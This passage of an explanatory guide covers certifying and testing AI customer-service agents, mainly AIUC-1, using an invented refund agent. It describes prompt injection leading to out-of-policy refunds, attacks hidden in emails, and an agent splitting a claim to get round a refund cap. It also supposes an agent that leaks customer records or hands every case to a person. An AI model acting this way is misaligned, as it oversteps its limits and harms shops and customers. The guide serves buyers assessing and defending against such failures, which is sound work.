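| C011 | Output outside the agent's job | A customer asks how to treat a burn from the kettle |
| C012 | Other high-risk output on the vendor's list of risks | A customer asks whether the shop has flagged their account |
| D002 | Made-up information | A customer asks about a five-year guarantee that doesn't exist |
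| D004 | Unauthorised tool calls, access to restricted information, and decisions beyond the agent's scope | A customer demands $260 |

D003 requires the vendor to prevent the tool-call behavior that D004 tests for. AIUC's recommended safeguards include a list of approved tools, a check on the details of each call before it runs, rate limits, transaction caps, and a log of every call. The vendor of the refund agent could show the auditor the $200 setting, a daily refund limit, and last month's log.

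D004 requires the vendor to appoint outside experts to test tool calls. *Third-party testing of tool calls* on myctrl.tools, an independent copy of an earlier release, lists the requirement as mandatory and a tool-call testing report as the evidence.

The D004 test could catch an agent that gets around the cap by splitting a $260 claim in two. An auditor who saw only the settings could easily miss this, because everything the vendor submitted under D003 would be accurate.

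AIUC divides its recommended activities into those a vendor "should" carry out and those it "may". The optional group includes human approval for sensitive actions, a separate identity for each agent, and logs that reveal tampering. Separate identities would help with the borrowed logins described earlier, and the logs would help with the faked transcripts. AIUC itself proposed to the FSB that every agent in scope should have its own identity. A certified vendor may well have all these safeguards, but the shop would have to ask the vendor to find out.

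The vendor also influences what the outside testers look for. Under C001, it lists the agent's risks and grades their severity. AIUC recommends basing the scope and methods of most outside tests on that list. If the vendor never thought of double refunds, the tester could overlook them too.

The requirements specify what outside testers must test and how often, but not how many attempts to make, how many times to repeat a test, or what pass rate is good enough. None of the six requirements covers whether the agent completes its ordinary tasks, so an agent that passed every refund request to a human could do well on all of them.

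The two requirements on society cover cyberattacks and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. For both, the main recommended evidence is test results from the developer of the underlying model. That seems sensible for a refund agent, since its vendor is unlikely to know more about bioweapons than the model's developer. But it means that one of the six areas can rest on tests of the model rather than the agent.

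### From scoping to certificate

Certification starts with deciding what to certify. Why You Should Join, a newsletter that promotes start-ups to job-seekers, gives the example of a support agent that can create tickets, issue refunds and read earlier chats. The vendor and AIUC list these tools, the data the agent can reach, and the decisions it must hand to a person. The tests are based on this list and would include attempts to get refunds that the policy doesn't allow.

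The rest typically takes four to eight weeks, according to Schellman's *What is AIUC-1* (2026). Schellman was the first firm accredited to audit against AIUC-1 and sells these audits. It describes the following steps:

1. AIUC gathers the vendor's policies, technical documents and testing procedures, and looks for gaps.
2. AIUC works with the vendor to close the gaps.
3. AIUC tests the agent for problems such as hijacking, data leaks and unsafe tool calls.
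4. The auditor examines the evidence and decides whether the agent meets the standard.

The auditor's report then goes to AIUC, which issues the certificate. Mindgard, which sells security tests for AI, says in *AIUC-1 Explained* (2026) that the auditor is responsible for the testing, but AIUC's own account agrees with Schellman's.

Audit firms describe the auditor's role differently. Sensiba writes that the auditor must review production code, configuration and logs. BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* describes an "Operational Controls Audit" of the vendor's governance, policies, processes and operational controls. The two firms may do similar work in practice, but an auditor who reads the refund tool's code is more likely to notice that the cap applies to each payment separately.

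Schellman stresses that it acts only as an assessor, never as a consultant. AIUC acts as both, helping the vendor close gaps in step 2 and testing the result in step 3, so it may judge a safeguard it helped to design. An outsider would probably find it easier to report that the safeguard doesn't work.

In *Underwriting Superintelligence*, a Cognitive Revolution interview whose host has invested in AIUC, founders Rune Kvist and Rajiv Dattani explain how they choose tests. They keep a database of incidents, such as the Air Canada chatbot that made up a refund policy, and add attacks and failures from new research. They use this to decide which harms to check for and which safeguards and tests each harm needs.

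Kvist said that deciding when to stop testing is a judgement call that depends on how much assurance there is a market for. The same is probably true of most security testing. The vendor pays for the certificate and mainly needs enough testing to satisfy its customers. A customer that never asks about the tests gives the vendor little reason to pay for more.

Mindgard says AIUC's test library has over 5,000 scenarios. These include many versions of the same kinds of attack, so the number of independent tests may be far smaller.

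The response to a failure also matters. In the newsletter's example, the agent issues a full refund outside the policy after a prompt injection. The vendor then adds a policy check and human approval for large amounts, and AIUC repeats the failed cases until they pass.

A vendor could pass such a retest by blocking one particular wording. The shop would learn more from a retest that uses new attacks on the same weakness, and from a report that includes the original failures.

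### A year's certificate and a quarter's test

The certificate lasts a year, during which AIUC tests the agent at least every quarter. This is an advantage over an annual audit because new attacks appear, and a vendor may replace the model or rewrite the prompt several times a year. C002 also requires the vendor to run its own tests before any change important enough to need formal approval.

Controls are reviewed less often than tool calls are tested. An auditor who saw the payment service's settings in January may not look at them again until the following January. The quarterly tool-call test should catch a cap that stops working in the meantime, provided the tester tries that cap again.

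It isn't clear what happens if the agent fails in month six. Mindgard found no published procedure for failures or grace periods, and suggests that a failed test puts the certificate at risk. AIUC could reasonably give the vendor time to fix the problem instead of withdrawing the certificate the same day, but meanwhile the shop might see a valid certificate for an agent that had just failed. Zeltser describes the certificate as reflecting only the annual audit.

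The usual certificate also covers the vendor's product, not the shop's version of it. Kvist said AIUC was experimenting with certifying an agent for one customer, using that customer's policies. He gave the example of a bank that wants to know whether a support agent will work with its rules and customers. For the refund agent, this would mean testing with the shop's returns policy and payment service, which is much closer to what the shop needs to know.

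### The vendor chooses the scope and the auditor

Zeltser's first objection is that the standard contains no definition of an agent. Each vendor can therefore draw that line itself and pick the product it wants certified. AIUC proposed a definition to the FSB in July, but the requirements and controls in that month's release don't include one.

A vendor might sell both a chatbot that answers questions about opening hours and an agent that issues refunds. It could get only the chatbot certified, which has no payment tool, and put the AIUC-1 logo on its home page. The certificate would be accurate, but it wouldn't cover the refund agent. Someone has to set the scope, and the vendor knows the product best, so choosing this scope would be less of a fault than not telling customers about it.

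The vendor also chooses its auditor. Auditing firms compete for repeat business, and Zeltser writes that promises of a "fast and easy" audit have threatened the credibility of SOC reports. A vendor that dislikes one firm's questions about its payment logs can hire another firm the next year. Sensiba lists five other firms that audit against AIUC-1, including BDO and Grant Thornton.

AIUC-1's design somewhat limits the damage a lenient auditor can do, because AIUC runs the technical tests whichever firm the vendor hires. Such an auditor could accept a weak incident plan but couldn't make the agent pass a hijacking test. This protection depends on the quality of AIUC's own testing, which raises the question of who supervises AIUC.

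### Who accredits the auditors

An ISO/IEC 42001 certifier can seek approval from an accreditation body, which checks that the certifier is competent. Accounting Today's *Schellman takes the lead as an AI watchdog* reports that Schellman worked with ANAB, an American accreditation board, from February to about the end of September. ANAB watched the firm carry out audits before deciding whether it could act as a certifier.

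Accreditation bodies can work from ISO/IEC 42006, a 2025 standard for organisations that certify AI management systems. India's accreditation board, NABCB, has certifiers show how their documents meet the standard's requirements on a form titled *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026).

AIUC-1's auditors go through a similar process. Sensiba, for example, has provisional accreditation while it completes a witness audit, in which the accrediting body watches the firm at work. But AIUC does the accrediting itself, so an auditor who thought AIUC's tests were too easy would be criticising the company that decides whether it may keep auditing.

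Outside accreditation doesn't remove every conflict of interest, because the vendor still pays the certifier under ISO/IEC 42001. Even a well-supervised audit of the vendor's management doesn't show whether a customer can talk the agent into a $260 refund. For that question, a tool-call test is more useful to the shop than an independent management audit, even if the company running the test has a known conflict. This holds only if the vendor shares the test report as well as the certificate.

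### One company in several roles

In Zeltser's view, the most serious problem is that AIUC writes the standard, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that certification makes available. He cites security researcher Zack Korman, who has argued that this creates conflicts of interest at every step.

Zeltser compares AIUC's certification to credit ratings. Before the 2008 financial crisis, companies paid the agencies that rated them, which contributed to inflated ratings. AIUC likewise earns money from the vendors it certifies. Kvist and his interviewer put the price of certification in the five or six figures, depending on the product.

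AIUC replies that the insurance makes it careful. Kvist told Fortune (2025) that insurance "creates financial incentives to reduce the risk". In the podcast interview, he argued that the rating agency Moody's had nothing at stake except trust, whereas AIUC would lose money if the agents it certified caused large losses. He also pointed to the UL mark on electrical goods, which grew out of insurers' efforts to prevent fires.

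The strength of this reply depends on how AIUC makes money from insurance. Dattani said AIUC would become a managing general agent, which designs and sells policies on behalf of insurers, and would have no insurance balance sheet of its own from which to pay claims. He said the insurers would tie AIUC's pay to their profit on the policies, so AIUC would earn little or nothing if losses were large.

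Other descriptions emphasize sales more. According to the newsletter, firms like AIUC typically earn most of their income as commission on premiums, and may get a bonus if claims stay low and sales are high enough. Mindgard also describes AIUC's income as commission, possibly with a bonus for low losses. None of these accounts gives the percentages.

An invented example shows why the difference matters. Suppose AIUC could loosen its tests, which would bring in more customers but double the claims. Under the table's first arrangement, AIUC gets 15% of premiums, plus another 3% if claims stay below half of premiums. Under the second, it gets 30% of the premiums left after claims.

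| | Strict tests | Looser tests |
|---|---|---|
| Premiums | $10 million | $12.5 million |
| Claims | $4 million | $8 million |
| AIUC's income from commission and bonus | $1.8 million | $1.875 million |
| AIUC's income from a share of the profit | $1.8 million | $1.35 million |

AIUC would earn $75,000 more by loosening the tests if it received commission and a bonus, even after losing the bonus. It would earn $450,000 less if it received a share of the profit instead. Certification fees would probably rise in both cases, since more vendors would pass.

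The example covers only one year. Kvist argued that in the longer run, insurers will stop working with AIUC if losses are large, and it will go out of business. This is a serious deterrent, but it works only once the insurers notice the losses, and rating agencies also depended on their reputations.

Dattani said that insurers have little history of AI losses, so they can price policies using the results of AIUC's own attacks on an agent. If those attacks miss a weakness, the agent gets both a certificate and an underpriced policy. The insurer would find out from claims, perhaps long after a business had started using the agent.

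Many failures would never lead to an insurance claim. A vendor can get a certificate without buying the insurance, and then the insurer loses nothing when the agent fails. Insured vendors usually have to pay the first part of any loss themselves. A hundred wrong refunds of $64 add up to $6,400, which might fall below that amount, and Dattani acknowledged that insurers may not see small losses. The insurance therefore gives AIUC a better reason to look for a data breach than for the everyday mistakes that would annoy the shop's customers.

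The insurance probably makes AIUC somewhat more careful than a tester with only its reputation at stake, but much less careful than a company that had to pay the claims. AIUC discloses its commercial interest in outside assurance and warns that relying on a few assurance providers or test methods can give many buyers the same false confidence. It also told the FSB that an assessor's independence, conflicts of interest, methods and findings should be transparent. By that measure, AIUC should publish how its insurance commission works.

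AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* responds to proposals in which a government would license private organisations to compete to certify the most advanced AI developers. It argues that safety auditors have a conflict of interest if developers choose them, and that compulsory liability insurance would instead have insurers assess the risk with their own capital at stake.

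The proposal is about AI developers, but the same reasoning applies to a refund agent. An insurer that covers the theft of a customer database has good reason to test the email tool thoroughly before selling the policy. But it would have little more reason than AIUC to look for failures too small to lead to a claim, such as missing receipts.

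## What a buyer should check before relying on the report

The shop can't count on the vendor, the certifier or an insurer to look for every failure that would matter to it, so somebody at the shop has to read the test report. Suppose the vendor of the refund agent sends one with this summary: "5,000 simulations, 98% passed, no critical findings". (The report is invented, and so is everything the checks below find in it.)

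An outside assessor ran the tests in March, and the shop plans to switch the agent on in December. By then the vendor will have moved the agent to a newer model and added two tools, one that credits loyalty points and one that changes a delivery address. The shop also wants to raise the refund limit from $200 to $1,000.

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) searched for public information on 30 prominent agents. It found nothing about outside testing for 23 of them and no internal safety results for 25. HubSpot, for example, names the firm that ran a penetration test on its agents but publishes no method or results. Vendors may show a customer more than they publish, so a buyer should ask for the full report and its annexes.

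| Check | What to ask for | Adequate answer | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it the same agent? | The page that lists the tested configuration | Exact model and prompt versions, every tool and its limits, memory settings and filters, all matching what the shop will run | "The agent" or "our latest model", with no versions |
| Did the assessor test actions? | One complete transcript, with the test database before and after | The grader checked payments, emails and records | Scores for "responses" only |
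| Did the test shop resemble the real one? | A list of differences between the test and production | The shop's own policy and the same permissions | "A realistic environment", with no details |
| Which cases, and how many runs? | Results for each template | Many different cases, including invalid claims, with several runs of each | A single total |
| Were the attacks serious? | The attack log | Attacks written for this agent, planted in emails and repeated | A public list of jailbreaks, each tried once |
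| Who graded the attempts? | The grading rules and the grader's error rate | People read a random sample of passes as well as the failures | People read only the failures, or nothing |
| What failed? | Every failure, with its severity, fix and retest | Severity levels that suit the shop, and retests by the assessor | "No critical findings", with "critical" left undefined |
| Who tested, and on what terms? | The terms of engagement | The payer, the access, the time allowed and the vendor's rights over the text | The vendor could change or block the findings |
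| What are the dates, exclusions and duties? | Those pages, and the sentence that states when the results expire | Recent tests, few exclusions, and duties the shop can carry out | Duties that appear only in the contract |

### Whether it is the same agent

Buyers of ordinary business software already check whether an audit report covers the product they are buying. In *An Expert's Guide to Reviewing SOC 2 Reports*, Yawn tells readers who have time for only one section to read the description of the system. In Yawn's example, a buyer knows that a vendor runs its product on Amazon's cloud, but the report doesn't mention Amazon, so the auditor may have examined a different product.

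An agent needs a longer description than a model because its harness also affects the results. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) recommends that benchmark reports identify both the model and the harness configuration. Few public results include this much detail. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) examined over 100,000 published results and found that 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric lacked at least one basic setting needed to reproduce the score.

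One page of the vendor's report clearly lists the tested configuration: the March model, a prompt dated 2 March, five tools, a $200 limit, and memory switched off. This shows that nobody has tested the agent the shop will run, which has a different model, seven tools, a higher limit, and a memory of past customers.

The shop couldn't have worked this out if the page had named only "the agent". *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* warns that when the scope is this vague, the certificate usually doesn't cover what the buyer will use.

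### Whether the assessor tested actions in a similar shop

An annex splits the 5,000 simulations into two groups. In 4,000 of them, the agent had no tools and could only write replies, and it passed 3,980. In the other 1,000, it could use its tools, and it passed 920. The overall pass rate was 98%, but the agent failed 8% of the time when it could use tools.

The shop can spot this without technical knowledge, because a transcript from the first group contains no tool calls, however well the agent explains the refund it would have made.

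The 1,000 simulations with tools took place in a test shop with the vendor's sample returns policy, which allows returns for 14 days. The real shop allows 30 days and makes exceptions at Christmas. The agent might follow the real policy just as well, but the report contains no evidence that it does.

The annex also describes the $200 limit as part of the test payment tool. It doesn't specify whether the product has such a limit, so the shop makes a note to find out.

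### Whether the cases and attacks were varied enough

The assessor wrote 50 templates and ran 100 variants of each once. Only ten templates involved tools, so the evidence about the agent's actions comes from ten situations and is much weaker than 1,000 independent tests would provide. Nine of the ten were valid claims, so the report provides little evidence about whether the agent rejects invalid ones.

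The results for each template are more useful than the total. Of the 80 failures with tools, 60 came from one template, in which a customer with two recent orders asks for a refund on one and the agent refunds the other. The agent failed 20 times in 900 (2.2%) on the other nine templates. The shop can therefore send customers with two recent orders to a person.

The attack testing is the weakest part of the report. The assessor took 500 jailbreaks from a public collection and typed each one into the chat once. The agent had no tools in these simulations, so even a successful jailbreak couldn't have made it send money to a thief. The assessor didn't hide any attacks in emails, where a hijacker would put them, and didn't adapt or repeat any that failed.

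OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes guidance on software security, wrote *Vendor Evaluation Criteria for AI Red Teaming Providers & Tooling v1.0* to help buyers distinguish meaningful attacks from superficial "jailbreak-only" testing. Help Net Security's *Picking an AI red teaming vendor is getting harder* summarises the guide's warning signs, which include stock jailbreaks passed off as original work, promises of complete coverage, and tests that check a model's output but ignore its tool calls. Good signs include attacks that run over several messages, new findings from custom tests, reproducible results, and people who verify the serious findings.

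The invented report shows two of the warning signs. The shop could ask the assessor for one attack written specifically for the refund agent and the log of every attempt, which an assessor who did the work can send the same day.

The security-testing firm usd, which sells such tests, objects that the criteria concentrate on the AI and neglect the websites, databases and permissions around it. But a separate guide, OWASP's *AI security testing*, lists conventional security testing as one of three strategies for testing an AI system. For the refund agent, this would include checking whether a stranger can log in to the page where the vendor edits the prompt.

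A skilled tester can also spend the time on the wrong threat. *AI Red-Teaming Design*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, compares this to testing a bank's security. Lockpicks help a tester who is breaking into the building, but would look suspicious on one who is trying to talk the staff into something. The bank has to decide which threat matters more, or it may end up with a false sense of security. The shop should tell the assessor that it worries most about stolen refunds and leaked addresses.

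### How the assessor graded passes and described failures

A program checked the payments in the 1,000 simulations that included tools, and a model graded the 4,000 replies. People read all 100 failures but none of the passes, so their review could only raise the score.

Suppose the shop persuades the assessor to read 60 of the 920 passes with tools, chosen at random, and three of them skipped the identity check. The shop then knows that the grader wasn't checking for that step. If 5% of all 920 skipped it, 46 more attempts should have failed, and the pass rate with tools falls from 92% to about 87%. This estimate is rough because the sample is small, and the true share could be from about 1% to 14%.

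A buyer should check what the report means by "no critical findings". The annex defines a critical finding as a loss of more than $10,000 or the exposure of more than 100 customers' records. Each simulation began with a database of 20 customers and $3,000 worth of orders, so hardly any mistake could have qualified.

SOC 2 reports use the phrase "no instances of occurrence" for a similar situation. According to Compass IT Compliance's *How to Read a SOC 2 Report*, it means that the auditor couldn't test a control because the event that triggers it never happened. A careless reader might mistake this for a pass.

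The assessor rated the 60 refunds on the wrong order "medium", which may have been fair with a $200 limit. With a $1,000 limit, the same mistake can cost five times as much. The shop should assign its own rating to each failure on the list.

A list of failures isn't in itself a reason to reject the agent. Yawn writes that a qualified opinion, in which a SOC 2 auditor has found at least one problem, is common and "not the end of the world". The follow-up matters more. Deloitte's *Reviewing third-party SOC reports* (2025) advises readers to ask whether the auditor tested the fix, and notes that a company's own response to a problem may appear in an unaudited part of the report.

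In the invented report, the vendor responded to the wrong-order refunds by adding a line to the prompt that tells the agent to ask which order the customer means. The assessor didn't rerun the template, so the only measured failure rate for a customer with two orders is still 60%.

### Who tested the agent, and on what terms

*Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) scored 20 evaluation reports on advanced AI models, published between 2023 and early 2025, from 0 (no information) to 2 (comprehensive) on nine aspects. The reports did fairly well on what the evaluators had tested, with an average of 1.25. They averaged 0.35 on the evaluators' access and resources, and 0.15 on the integrity of the process, which includes how the company chose and paid the evaluators.

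| Information | Reports that included it |
|---|---|
| Evaluators' expertise | 12 of 20 |
| Access, computing resources and time | 7 of 20 |
| Selection of evaluators, conflicts of interest or contract terms | 3 of 20 |
| Changes that would make the results obsolete | 0 of 20 |

Even the three reports in the third row mostly described contracts with people who had done the same tasks for comparison, not contracts with the evaluators. The scores measure how fully the reports described the work, so a poorly described test may still have been a good one. The sample also contains reports on models, many by the models' developers, so reports on customer-service agents could be better or worse.

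There is little sign of general improvement since then. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes public reporting on outside audits of AI developers as inconsistent and cites analyses that found its quality had declined.

The refund agent's vendor chose the assessor and paid a fixed fee, which is normal and less worrying than a fee that depended on the result. The terms of engagement contain two bigger problems. The assessor worked for two weeks through a demonstration account and copied the configuration page from the vendor without checking it. The vendor also had the right to approve the report's text.

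*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that developers have only a narrow right to remove information, and that evaluators control the text and state whether any removals affect their conclusions. This is achievable, since Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR non-public information for a risk report that METR could publish without their approval. The shop can ask the assessor for one sentence: "The vendor could correct facts and remove trade secrets, but could not change our findings." If the assessor won't write it, the shop should assume that the vendor changed something.

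### Dates, exclusions and the shop's duties

The tests ended on 14 March, almost nine months before the launch. Readers of SOC 2 reports face a similar gap between the end of an audit and the day they rely on it. Deloitte suggests asking for a bridge letter, in which the company states whether its controls have changed materially since the audit. The refund agent's vendor could write one, but an accurate letter would have to include the new model and tools. Because a bridge letter is the company's own statement, Deloitte recommends further evidence when the gap is long.

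According to the report's exclusions, the assessor didn't test attachments, languages other than English, or the company that supplies the model. SOC 2 auditors also often leave out suppliers, and the buyer then needs the supplier's own report. Here the shop mainly needs to know whether the model supplier announces changes in advance and whether the vendor passes those announcements on.

The last page lists the customer's duties, including "Customers must enforce refund limits in their own payment systems." So the $200 limit belonged to the test shop, and the product has no refund limit of its own. If a shop connects the agent to its payment service without setting a limit there, a hijacked agent could refund any amount the service allows.

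SOC 2 reports contain a similar list of controls that customers must provide. Deloitte points out that the auditor lists these controls but doesn't test them, even though the vendor's own controls may not be sufficient without them. The shop should assign each duty to a named person and test it before launch.

The report doesn't specify when its results expire. The checklist in *Audit Cards* includes a suitable question: which changes to the system or its use would make the evaluation obsolete?

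### What has changed since March

AIUC gives a list of changes that should prompt a new look at an agent. The table applies it to the refund agent.

| Possible material change | The refund agent in December |
|---|---|
| Model, its provider, fine-tuning or safety settings | Newer model |
| Prompts, policies, information sources or guardrails | New line about customers with two orders; the shop's own returns policy |
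| Data sources, their sensitivity, or the mix of real data | Loyalty accounts |
| Tools, connected systems or outside communication | Two new tools |
| Identities, permissions, spending authority or approval thresholds | Limit of $1,000 |
| Memory, autonomy, delegation or work with other agents | Memory switched on |
| Monitoring, logging, recovery or human oversight | Unknown; the shop should ask |
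| Hosting, supply chain or critical suppliers | The shop's payment company |
| Scale, location, customers or intended use | The shop's customers |
| Threats, incidents, worse performance or newly found abilities | Nine months of new attacks |

A change on the list doesn't automatically invalidate the earlier results. Correcting a spelling mistake in the prompt is rarely a material change, but raising the refund limit clearly is.

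The buyer then traces each change to the risks, controls and tests it affects. AIUC generally prefers a targeted reassessment to a full one if the buyer can show which parts of the system haven't changed. For example, if the vendor had only added the loyalty tool, repeating every test of the agent's politeness would add little. The assessor could instead test whether the agent credits points to the right account and whether a customer can collect both points and a refund for the same kettle.

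The assessor should still rerun a few of the old cases. The harness gives the model a description of every tool, so a new tool can change how the agent uses the old ones. For example, an agent given a new tool for crediting points might start offering points to customers who are owed money.

The $1,000 limit also needs new test cases. The agent was supposed to pass a $600 claim to a person in March, but in December it should pay the claim if it is valid. No March test covers that decision.

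The newer model is the hardest change to isolate because it affects every decision the agent makes, so the assessor has to repeat all the tests of the agent's behaviour. But it doesn't affect a limit in the payment service, so the assessor can reuse the evidence about that limit until somebody changes the service. The assessor can also reuse the March templates, test shop and grading program after correcting them, which should make the second round cheaper.

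The $1,000 limit and the new tools take the agent outside its operating envelope, so the shop should test them before switching them on.

### A small acceptance test

The shop can run a useful test of its own in a few days. It needs a test copy of the agent, configured as it will be at launch, and a test account with its payment company.

1. Someone sends requests directly to the payment service, using the agent's account and bypassing the model. They try a refund one dollar over the limit, two refunds on one order that together exceed the limit, and a second refund on an order the shop has already refunded. The service should refuse to let any of these through.
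2. The shop chooses 40 cases. Twenty are ordinary claims based on old emails, with the personal details changed. Twelve are claims the agent should refuse or pass to a person. Eight are emails with hidden instructions, each worded differently.
3. For each case, someone who knows the returns policy writes down which payments, emails and changes to records should result.
4. The shop runs five of the cases to find broken tools and unclear instructions. Singapore AISI recommends starting with a small sample for this reason.
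5. It then runs all 40 cases five times each, resetting the data every time, and checks the payments and the outbox before reading the replies.
6. Somebody reads every failed attempt and at least 20 of the passes.

The shop should set the pass marks before it sees any results. Singapore AISI suggests identifying failures that are unacceptable no matter how good the overall score is, then fixing and retesting until they are gone. For the refund agent, these could be paying the wrong person, exceeding the limit, and revealing another customer's details. For lesser failures, such as a missing receipt, the shop can give its own staff the same 40 emails and compare their results with the agent's.

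A second set of results is worth having even if the vendor's report is good. Reuel and colleagues found that 98.2% of the model-benchmark pairs they examined had results from only one party. When several organisations had reported the same metric, their scores differed by more than the researchers' 5% threshold in about half the cases.

The acceptance test is good at finding problems but can't show that serious failures are rare. Even if the agent makes no unacceptable mistake in 200 attempts, its failure rate on similar requests could be about 7%. This is because the attempts cover only 40 different cases, and the five runs of each case may all turn out alike.

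The shop can learn more by having a person approve the first 500 real refunds before they are paid. At three minutes each, this takes 25 hours. If none of the 500 is wrong, the failure rate for similar refunds is probably below about 0.6%. People who approve refunds all day may stop looking closely, so a supervisor should add a few deliberately wrong ones to the queue and see whether the staff catch them.

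### Who answers for a wrong refund

A customer who doesn't get a refund will complain to the shop and has probably never heard of the vendor. The shop may also be legally responsible. The UK Competition and Markets Authority's *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) says a business is responsible for an agent's actions as it is for an employee's, even if another company supplied the agent. A business that breaks consumer law can be fined up to 10% of its worldwide turnover and may have to compensate customers.

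The guidance also expects a business to check that its supplier has taken appropriate steps to prepare the agent, and to monitor it afterwards. It gives the example of an agent that handles refunds but doesn't always apply the business's extended returns policy. The refund agent could easily make this mistake, because the assessor tested it with a 14-day policy and the shop allows 30 days.

Leaving responsibility with the buyer also makes practical sense. The vendor can't foresee every way customers will use its agent, and only the shop can set the limit in its payment service or decide who reviews difficult claims. But the shop can't inspect the model, so it would be unfair for the vendor to carry no responsibility. A contract can require the vendor to announce changes, share test results and pay for losses its mistakes cause. The shop may recover its money this way, but it still has to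 treat the customer fairly in the meantime.

The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* (2026) advises auditors to confirm that a company using AI has assessed its own configuration and doesn't rely only on its providers' audits. If the company has put off fixing a problem, the auditor should look for a record that somebody formally accepted the risk.

### Rely, limit, retest or decline

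The shop cannot rely on the report as it stands, because the agent, the limits and the policy no longer match those in the test, and the assessor did not try serious attacks.

The buyer could use the agent with tighter limits. It needs much less evidence to rely on an agent that can pay at most $50 than on one that can pay $1,000. The limits have to be in software the agent can't change. Human approval also works if the staff have time to read what they approve.

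A retest makes sense when the vendor cooperates and the gaps are specific. The shop should decline if the vendor won't identify the model or share the failures, or if a serious failure remains that no outside limit can contain. For example, if the agent can read every customer's orders and sometimes reveals them, a refund cap won't help. The vendor would have to restrict the order lookup to the customer who is writing.

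The best choice here is a limited launch and a retest. The shop runs its acceptance test on the December model. If it finds no unacceptable failures, it switches the agent on with the two new tools disconnected and a $200 limit set in the payment service. Staff handle customers with two recent orders and approve the first 500 refunds.

Meanwhile, the assessor tests the December version with both tools and the $1,000 limit, including attacks planted in emails. The shop records the agent as conditionally approved, along with these conditions, the open findings, and the name of the manager who accepted them. The limit stays at $200 until the manager has read the retest and signed a new decision.
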